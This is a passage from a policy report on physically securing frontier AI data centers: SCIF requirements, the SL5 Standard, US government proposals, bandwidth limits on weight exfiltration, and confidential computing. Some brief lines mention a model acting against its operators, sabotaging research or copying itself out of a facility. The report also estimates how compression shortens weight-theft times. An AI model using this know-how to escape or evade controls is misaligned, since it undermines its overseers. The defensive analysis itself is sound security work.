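Aschenbrenner thought that only the government could provide this level of security, and expected it to take charge of the most advanced AI development by about 2027 or 2028. He was less definite about who would pay, suggesting either an arrangement like the Defense Department's with large weapons manufacturers or a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan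 Project to develop human-level AI, but Congress has not created one.

### The January 2025 order on federal sites

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed an executive order that came closer to regulating private training sites. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land for AI data centers. Companies would compete for leases, pay the full cost of construction and aim to have the sites running by the end of 2027. The leases would require them to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights.

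The departments would have enforced those terms as landlords, which would have given the government some authority over commercial training even without a classified contract. Its authority would have applied only at sites the government leased out, so a company could have avoided the terms by building on private land.

Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before its approach had been properly tested. His replacement order still allowed for leasing federal land but focused on faster permits. The Energy Department had already published a list of 16 possible sites, and on July 24 it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

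### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), released the same day as the new order, recommends high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. These must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a requirement close to RAND's definition of SL5. Under the plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would write new technical standards with industry, and agencies would make more use of classified computing.

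A separate part of the plan makes the much softer recommendation that agencies work with private AI developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The plan doesn't propose a required security level, inspections or government sponsorship for their buildings.

The AI Action Plan provides no money, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it doesn't bind agencies or companies. White House officials expected to carry out its policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The first public draft responding to the plan's call for standards, NIST's SP 800-239, came out four days after the twelve-month mark and doesn't cover the building itself.

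### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the five security levels, proposes a larger government program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). He argues that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a capable state, and he doubts that anyone will build one without government support.

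His plan for facilities has three stages:

1. NIST's AI center and the Defense and Energy Departments study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, which existing buildings they could convert, and what legal authority they would need.
2. The Defense or Energy Department pays for small pilot sites that run finished models but can't train large ones. The pilots would test equipment, train staff and do sensitive government work.
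3. One of those departments leads construction of full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilot sites would also provide emergency storage for model weights. If a company discovered after training that its model would be dangerous if stolen, it could move the weights to a pilot site, but anyone who had already copied them from the original cluster would still have them.

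The third stage is expensive because one site could use up much of the money. At the prices assumed earlier, the example campus would cost about $17 billion to build and $13 billion to fill with accelerators. Nevo therefore suggests developing the necessary tools first and deciding later how widely to use them. His program also includes secure hardware, expedited clearances for key industry staff and quarterly test attacks by government teams.

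Parts of this program have begun separately, but no SL5 pilot site is publicly known as of early December 2026. RAND, on its own initiative and with philanthropic support, designed a secure data center for running finished models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has opened a data center institute, but cybersecurity is only one of the institute's six research areas, most of which concern energy, according to Executive Gov's *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands*. In October 2026, the NSA and other agencies published joint guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026), but this guidance doesn't fill the gap in standards for buildings.

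A classified pilot could exist without the public knowing. The Pentagon's main AI office has also become less open since Trump ordered it renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to resume sharing the kind of information its predecessor published.

### Security rules in the defense authorization acts

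Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defense policy law, requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires. According to *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026), the framework must focus on highly capable systems and impose protections comparable to those for national security systems. The department must then add the framework to its purchasing rules and its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, who have no new standard to meet until it does.

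The framework could eventually reach commercial training sites because it covers an acquired AI system's source code, its weights, and the methods and data used to develop it, as well as the system itself. If the Pentagon buys a model that the same company also sells to the public, and the weights are identical in both versions, protecting only the Pentagon's copy would leave the same file exposed in the commercial data hall. But the contracting rules apply to companies that develop, store or host AI for the department, and a company could argue that it trained the model for its other customers. The department's decision on this question will affect private data centers more than anything in the Action Plan.

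The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was still under negotiation at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House had passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. In June, MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the committee version also included a framework for approving and deploying AI models on the department's systems more quickly. Both measures concern the department's own use of AI.

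Another House provision would bar companies that lease military land from using data center equipment with certain foreign-made circuit boards, chips and other parts. Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reports that the Army objected because this could endanger more than $1.3 billion of private investment. At $17 million per megawatt, that sum would build about 76 megawatts of capacity, slightly more than the Utah Data Center has. The provision addresses tampered hardware, a threat that walls can't stop, but it doesn't set a standard for the buildings.

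### The request for government-owned AI sites

The Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" is the largest proposal for government-owned data centers. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to buy supercomputers and accelerators and to support highly secure data centers. That sum is part of a $46 billion request for government-owned AI infrastructure.

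The published budget documents divide the money slightly differently, according to *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. By its account, the $29.5 billion is for computers and chips, another $12.3 billion is for building and upgrading data centers, including protected rooms for classified data, and $4.2 billion is for related equipment. These figures add up to $46 billion. If all $12.3 billion went to new construction at $17 million per megawatt, it would provide about 720 megawatts, or 11 times the power of the Utah center.

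Congress may never approve the money. The $46 billion is in a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes how leading Republican appropriators opposed that route as early as June. Lackey works for a company that sells AI software to the military, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports him on this point. It argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't meet the military's needs.

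The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defense budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions among the beneficiaries, but not AI data centers. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, so a party-line bill would have to pass before then. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the prospects for defense funding uncertain.

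### Commercial data centers on military land

The Army has meanwhile sought private money. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army's request for ideas drew 200 proposals. In November 2026, the Army offered land for data centers at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it won't consider proposals without a power plant.

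According to KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers*, developers would carry all the financial risk under 50-year leases and could sell spare computing power commercially. The Fort Hood site covers 207 acres. The example campus would need about 120 acres, including its 100-meter security margin, so it could fit if its power plant needed no more than the remaining 87.

A base's fence and guards can count as security in depth, but only if the data center is inside the guarded area. A developer may prefer a site at the edge of the base, where its workers and deliveries can avoid the main gate. Leasing land on a base also doesn't make the building a SCIF, so the tenant would still need a sponsor and classified work.

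Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House defense spending bill requires scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations. A permitting law that Trump signed on December 3 should speed up construction on public and private land. In *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, Neenan (2026) describes the law's rules on environmental reviews and electricity costs but mentions no security requirements for data centers.

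### Which proposals have a route to accreditation

Government ownership or funding isn't enough for SCIF accreditation, because the site must also handle SCI. The table shows whether each of the main proposals meets that requirement.

| Proposal | AI it would protect | Route to accreditation as a SCIF |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's isolated clusters | Private training | Only through a government project or classified contract |
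| January 2025 executive order | Private AI on federal land | None; the lease would set the security terms |
| Action Plan's high-security sites | Military and intelligence use | Sponsorship by an agency, for sites with SCI |
| Nevo's pilot sites | Government work, plus private models in an emergency | Sponsorship for the government work, if it involves SCI |
| Section 1513 | AI acquired by the Defense Department | A separate framework that doesn't confer accreditation |
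| AI Arsenal | Government use | Sponsorship by an agency, for sites with SCI |
| Army land leases | Mostly commercial use | Only if a tenant wins classified work |

The Pentagon has also considered plans for AI companies to train models on classified data in accredited data centers, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of a March 2026 report by *MIT Technology Review*. The government would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company employees might have limited access. The Pentagon intended to test the benefit of such training first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

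A hall built to SCIF standards for training on sensitive compartmented information (SCI) wouldn't secure commercial training, because it would protect a special version of the model while the commercial version it started from remained in an ordinary data center. The company couldn't sell the special version to the public, since a model trained on SCI could reveal it. Even within the military, the model might give one user an agent's name that only another user was cleared to know.

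### The dispute over the government's role

Aschenbrenner and Nevo argue that companies can't reach the highest security level alone, because only the government can check an applicant against intelligence files, share secret warnings about an attack or accredit a SCIF. Nevo adds that companies have too little economic incentive to invest in security, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it can lose ground to competitors that spend less. He cites Google DeepMind's published plan in 2025, which called for only SL2 protection for some models that could help cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's, which made no concrete security commitment for comparable models. Those plans may have changed since.

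Opponents of state control worry that it would slow research. Aschenbrenner accepts some delay. He thinks a 10 percent slowdown would hurt a company that accepted it alone, but the country would be better off if every company accepted it than if China could steal all their results. The slowdown could be much greater than 10 percent if researchers had to wait for approval to bring each change into a closed network. They could avoid that wait by working inside the secure boundary, but the citizenship rule for SCI would exclude many of them. The size of the slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether the government would make exceptions for foreign staff.

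Others fear that state control would concentrate too much power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose merging advanced AI development into one project for this reason, and are unsure whether a merger would improve security. Even if companies stayed independent, an agency could use accreditation to pressure them, because it can withdraw its sponsorship. KXXV reports that the Pentagon has already excluded some companies, including Anthropic, over policy disagreements. A company whose main training site depended on a Pentagon sponsor would find it hard to refuse the department's terms.

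A third view is that incentives and standards would be enough. The Action Plan takes roughly this approach to private developers, and Ferraro expects the Pentagon's contracting rules to influence the wider market. Companies could keep control of their research and adapt the rules to their own buildings. This could plausibly work for walls, alarms and hardware, which a company can buy once it knows the requirements. It is much weaker for vetting, because no standard can give a private employer access to intelligence files.

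The government could supply that missing help without owning the data centers. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for special screening rules in private industry. Congress could let agencies vet employees who handle the most valuable weights, even if their employer had no classified contract. A company could then find out whether a technician had ties to a foreign intelligence service without putting its entire training site under an agency's control. The agencies would gain some influence over whom AI companies could hire for those jobs, so the law would need to let rejected applicants appeal.

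## Choosing a partial set of SCIF requirements

A company without a government sponsor can't get a SCIF accredited, but it can follow whichever SCIF rules suit its site. Several published designs do this. They differ mainly in what they protect and how much contact they allow between the protected computers and the outside world.

### The SL5 Standard's two layers

The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in draft in March 2026, is the most detailed of these designs. It assumes an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of published research. It is intended mainly for AI companies close to automating their own research. Such a company could keep a model off the internet and still get much of its value by using it internally.

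The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any other network. Every computer on it must be in a Red Zone, a space enclosed by a continuous wall, floor and ceiling, with alarms, radio-frequency shielding and two interlocking doors at each entrance. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones, which can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, each in a single facility. They hold "covered models", whose abilities exceed a threshold that the company sets. Less capable models can run elsewhere on the SL5 Network. Research would work roughly like this:

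1. New data arrives in a separate staging area, where software screens it for material designed to corrupt a model. People review anything the software flags.
2. Researchers, or AI models working for them, write code and run experiments on the wider SL5 Network.
3. Code that needs direct access to the weights must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters a Weight Enclave. Nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave.
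4. Results leave the enclave over a link whose hardware limits how much data can pass each second. Larger transfers go on encrypted drives.

The limit on outgoing data is the last defense, intended to work even if an attacker has defeated all the others without anyone noticing. The screening in the first step is weaker, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't reliably catch malicious data from a sophisticated attacker.

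### Matching the rules to the threat

Companies following the standard choose a subset of ICD 705 according to the threats that concern them, but Thiergart and colleagues don't list which rules belong to which threat. A reasonable division would be:

| Threat | SCIF rules that help most | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and keys | Solid perimeter, alarms, limits on devices, escorts | Encryption and limits on outgoing data |
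| Theft of research ideas | Soundproofing, phone bans, visitor control | Rules on who may learn each idea |
| Sabotage | Construction security, controlled purchasing, escorts | Protected power and cooling, checks on code and training data |
| A model acting against its operators | Shielding, bans on wireless devices | Limits on what the model can run and send |

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal research ideas and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these ideas. The rules in the second row therefore matter mainly in offices.

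In practice, the draft leaves a company little freedom to choose a subset of the SCIF requirements. It requires soundproofing for every Red Zone, including data halls where nobody discusses secrets. It also sets a five-minute alarm response for open storage and omits the Tech Spec's 15-minute allowance for sites with security in depth. Because running racks need open storage, a company following the draft literally would need several guard posts on the example campus.

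### What version 0.1 leaves for later

This version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so it leaves out most ordinary security controls. Thiergart and colleagues also postpone measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility.

Some of the postponed decisions affect the building. The draft doesn't specify whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so the example campus could need 6,150 enclosures or eight. The draft also gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data. It is unclear whether accelerators with the required security features will be available by 2028 or 2029, when the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5.

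A web edition that Thiergart and colleagues updated on June 4, 2026 has 43 controls and appears to be the latest, but it is still version 0.1. A company that starts building now should therefore choose a layout that it can divide further, for example one with space for walls between halls.

### RAND's data center for finished models

The SL5 Network's isolation makes it unsuitable for serving customers. In a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5. RAND partly answers this question in its August 2026 design for secure inference data centers, which run finished models rather than train them.

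RAND's design divides the computer system into partitions, so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker access to the rest. One-way links, also called data diodes, connect the partitions, and formally verified protocols govern what may cross. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design always follows certain rules, whereas testing can only check a sample of cases. For example, an engineer might prove that the partition holding the weights can release only answers of a fixed length. The proof would still depend on the hardware working as the engineer assumed.

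To make such proofs manageable, the RAND report proposes simple, purpose-built components with as few features as possible. This makes the site inflexible. The report acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the site unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Restricted access may cost less than it seems. If nobody entered one of the example campus's halls for six months, about 4.5 percent of its accelerators would fail and go unrepaired, assuming a failure rate of 9 percent a year. The lost computing would be worth about $2.7 million, or slightly more than 2 percent of the hall's output over that period. Repair crews would cost far less, but an agency might accept the loss to keep people away from the model weights. Keeping software fixed is a bigger problem for a company that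 updates its models every few months.

RAND researchers believe companies or agencies could build these centers today with proven technology, but they also call for detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system remains unproven.

### Starting from existing standards

IAPS recommends a standard for AI data centers that would begin with current best practices and become stricter in phases until it could stop state attackers. Governments could refer to it in purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are. The report, which draws on 21 experts, also makes three other recommendations:

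- fund research on neglected problems, such as protecting AI chips against eavesdropping on their emissions
- have companies and governments share information about attacks and near misses
- identify components that come from China and move their production to more trusted countries

A phased standard is easier to adopt than the SL5 Standard, which starts with the hardest goal. But a company that met only the first phase might later have to add shielding under racks that were already running. IAPS itself notes that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start. Phasing would therefore work better for software and procedures than for floors, walls and conduits. IAPS wanted NIST to lead the work, and the July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson is a first step, although it does not cover the building.

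The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) examined how well several widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls, fit sites that train advanced models. It concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training. For instance, ordinary standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, but a training cluster's heaviest traffic passes between its own accelerators, where there may be no place to inspect it. The standards also cover checkpoints too little. These are saved states of a training run, and each one is a portable copy of the model.

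FAI proposes an overlay, a document that adds to or changes the controls in an existing standard. A company would start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where its accelerators and management networks need something different. The SL5 Standard is also an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, and it takes its rules for the building from ICD 705. An overlay would suit a company that adopts only some SCIF rules, because an outside inspector could see every rule the company had changed or dropped, and why.

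### Small rooms for outside auditors

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose SCIF-like rooms for a much narrower purpose, which is to protect model weights when AI companies let outsiders examine a model before release. Sharing the weights can lead to leaks. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked after Mistral shared it with several other companies. Meta's LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement, although Meta had intended to release it gradually to researchers and partners.

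A company could prevent such leaks by limiting auditors to sending the model questions and reading its answers. Volkov and colleagues argue that such audits are shallow because the auditors can't study the model's internal workings. In a secure room, auditors would have full access but leave their phones and storage devices outside. A less strict option is a laptop with no usable ports that only displays a session running on the company's computers.

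Either method limits an auditor mainly to what a person can read and remember. If a screen showed 5 kilobytes at a time, displaying two terabytes would take 400 million screens, or almost 13 years at one per second. Either method would protect research ideas much less well, since an auditor could remember them.

Volkov and colleagues describe SCIFs as having electromagnetic protection and armed guards, but the rules don't require either at every site, so the room may cost less than their description implies. At the builder's price quoted earlier, a 200-square-foot SCIF would cost about $200,000. Volkov and colleagues also suggest borrowing existing SCIFs, such as those at universities, but an agency would have to agree to this, and auditors without clearances would need escorts. A private room is more practical. Its terminals would still need a protected connection to the weights, so the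 room would count as part of a Red Zone under the SL5 Standard.

### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

Suppose a Weight Enclave on the example campus can send out no more than 1 megabyte per second. Copying the full 2-terabyte model would then take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, even if the thief could use the whole link.

Compression shortens this considerably. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance, although the tests were mainly on small models. A thief could also choose a smaller model, such as the one in the table with 100 billion weights at two bytes each.

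| What the thief takes | Data to send | Time at 1 MB per second | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 TB | 23 days | 30% |
| Full model, compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 35 hours | 93% |
| Full model, compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 5.6 hours | 99% |
| Smaller model | 200 GB | 56 hours | 89% |
| Smaller model, compressed 16 times | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 99% |

The last column assumes a 5 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. Brown and colleagues also assume a fixed daily chance of detection. The column shows that a limit of 23 days is useful only if the company is likely to notice the theft within that time.

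The limit must also apply to the campus as a whole. If all eight buildings held copies of the model and each had its own 1-megabyte link, a thief with access to all of them could take one-eighth of the weights from each. Stealing the full model would then take less than three days, and stealing a version compressed 100 times would take 42 minutes.

To make the most compressed version take 23 days, the company would have to lower the total limit to 10 kilobytes per second. To make it take a year, the limit would have to be about 630 bytes per second. How practical these limits are depends on who receives the output. A person reads about 25 bytes of text per second, so 10 kilobytes per second could serve 400 people reading continuously. But the same limit could carry the output of only 25 AI models writing code at 400 bytes per second each.

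Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also send out only a high-level research plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. These methods could work for internal research, but a public service with a million people reading at once would need 25 megabytes per second, enough to send out the full model in 22 hours. Such a service would have to rely much more on detecting theft and keeping attackers away from the weights.

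A bandwidth limit also does not protect encryption keys, because even the 630-byte limit would let a 32-byte key leak in a fraction of a second.

### What to keep, adapt or drop

The table below applies to a private company on the example campus that wants to protect commercial weights, keys and research ideas from foreign intelligence services. It assumes that none of the material is SCI. "Adapt" means keeping the purpose of a rule but changing the method.

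| Requirement | Training hall | Inference hall | Key room | Research office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | Keep: readable weights are present day and night | Keep: same reason | Keep, with steel mesh: a small theft could expose every stored copy | Keep: soundproof walls must reach the deck above anyway |
| Acoustics | Drop: no secret discussions | Drop: no secret discussions | Drop: staff can talk elsewhere | Keep: a short conversation can reveal an idea |
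| Shielding | Adapt: use distance and power filters, then measure | Adapt: measure earlier, because the weights stay the same for longer | Keep: keys are small enough to steal by radio | Adapt: shield if outsiders can get close |
| Alarms | Adapt: add fence sensors and aisle cameras | Adapt: same | Keep: respond within five minutes | Keep: papers and computers remain overnight |
| Escorts | Adapt: the escort must understand the repair, and the rack must be off | Adapt: same, with fewer visits | Keep: allow very few visitors | Keep: visitors could see screens |
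| Vetting | Adapt: private checks, open to non-citizens | Adapt: same | Adapt: the strictest private checks, with government help if available | Adapt: many researchers may be foreign |
| Destruction | Adapt: destroy drives and firmware chips, but return accelerators after clearing and inspecting them | Adapt: same | Keep: destroy all equipment | Adapt: use computers without drives, and shred paper |

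Research offices may need shielding more than the data halls do, because an office in San Francisco may share a wall with another company and is full of screens and keyboards. A specialist should assess the office before the company signs a lease.

The inference hall's column is for a hall with a controlled connection to its users. If the hall served the public over the internet, its walls would still stop an intruder, but they would block a smaller share of the possible routes of attack.

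A company that wants to claim SL5 would still need soundproofing and shielding in its data halls. The current draft also bans cameras used for collaboration in Red Zones but does not specify whether the ban covers security cameras. For such a company, this table is most useful as a list of exceptions to seek in the next version.

### Walls and network theft

Critics can fairly object that stronger walls are a poor use of money if attackers can steal weights over the internet. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or moving toward SL3, and she thought some were well below that. Her estimate was informal and may be out of date, but a company at that level would gain more from securing its network than from adding steel mesh to its walls.

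Walls become more valuable as network security improves, because once a training hall has no outside connection, an attacker needs an insider, a tampered component or a way into the building. SCIF rules address all three to some extent. For a new campus, the company should secure the network first but still build solid walls and suitable floors, because those are expensive to add later.

Even both together won't guarantee success. IAPS notes that foreign states frequently break into high-security government systems, so a company still needs to detect and limit a theft in progress.

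### Slower research and workarounds

Strict rooms slow researchers down. If 1,000 researchers each lost 15 minutes a day to lockers and security doors, the company would lose the equivalent of about 31 full-time researchers. The loss from limited tools and delayed approvals could be much larger. Volkov and colleagues don't estimate this loss for auditors, but they mention possible productivity reductions ranging from 20 percent to a factor of 10.

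Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the AI industry and thinks strict compartments would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubts that leading engineers would move to a remote data center. Under enough pressure, staff might discuss protected work in a café or rebuild an experiment on an ordinary computer, which would make the secure room counterproductive.

The SL5 Standard partly addresses this by banning interactive coding only inside Weight Enclaves. Researchers can still test ideas quickly on the wider network, from offices in cities where they want to live. This should make them less tempted to evade the rules, provided the wider network has enough computing power and useful models. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would benefit least, because they need direct access to the weights. The company should try the arrangement with one team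 before completing the offices, and treat frequent requests for exceptions as a sign that a rule needs changing.

### The path left open

Adopting only some SCIF requirements could leave attackers an easy way in. For example, Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own computers and laptops. A SCIF-grade data hall would not protect those copies, checkpoints in an ordinary storage building, or a management network that a contractor can reach from home.

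The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) raises a similar problem with network taps, devices that monitor traffic between accelerators and their users. A tap is effective only if it intercepts all or almost all communication. The paper is about checking compliance with international agreements on AI, but the point also applies to theft, since a bandwidth limit is also effective only if it covers all or almost all communication.

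Adopting every SCIF rule wouldn't close these paths either, because ICD 705 mainly covers the room. The company should list every place that holds weights, keys or important research, then trace each way they could leave. For example, it can safely drop soundproofing in a data hall if no one discusses secrets there, but it still has to inspect returned accelerators even if its network is secure. An outside inspector should review every requirement the company decides to drop.

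### Encryption inside the chip

Confidential computing could eventually reduce the need for a protected building. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected part of the hardware, and proves cryptographically which software it is running before it receives the key. Anthropic, which published a report on confidential computing with the security company Pattern Labs, describes the technique as one component of its effort to protect model weights. If the technique worked perfectly, the weights would be encrypted everywhere outside the chips. The protected area could then shrink from a whole building to the accelerators, and ordinary technicians could do most repairs.

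*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among possible security projects, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. It draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Several of its authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies. They disclosed this interest, and independent reviewers checked the paper.

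Current chips can't support such a small boundary. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. Malicious software might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in rented data centers, adds that securing data as it moves between devices doesn't stop someone from reconstructing a model from the weights in an accelerator's memory. Better encryption also wouldn't stop an intruder from cutting the power.

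The example campus replaces its accelerators every four or five years, while its walls may last for decades. The company should therefore ask for stronger protection now from chip makers, who have to design it in before production. In the meantime, it can build the perimeter, then relax the rules on escorts and disposal once independent tests show that the new chips resist physical attack.
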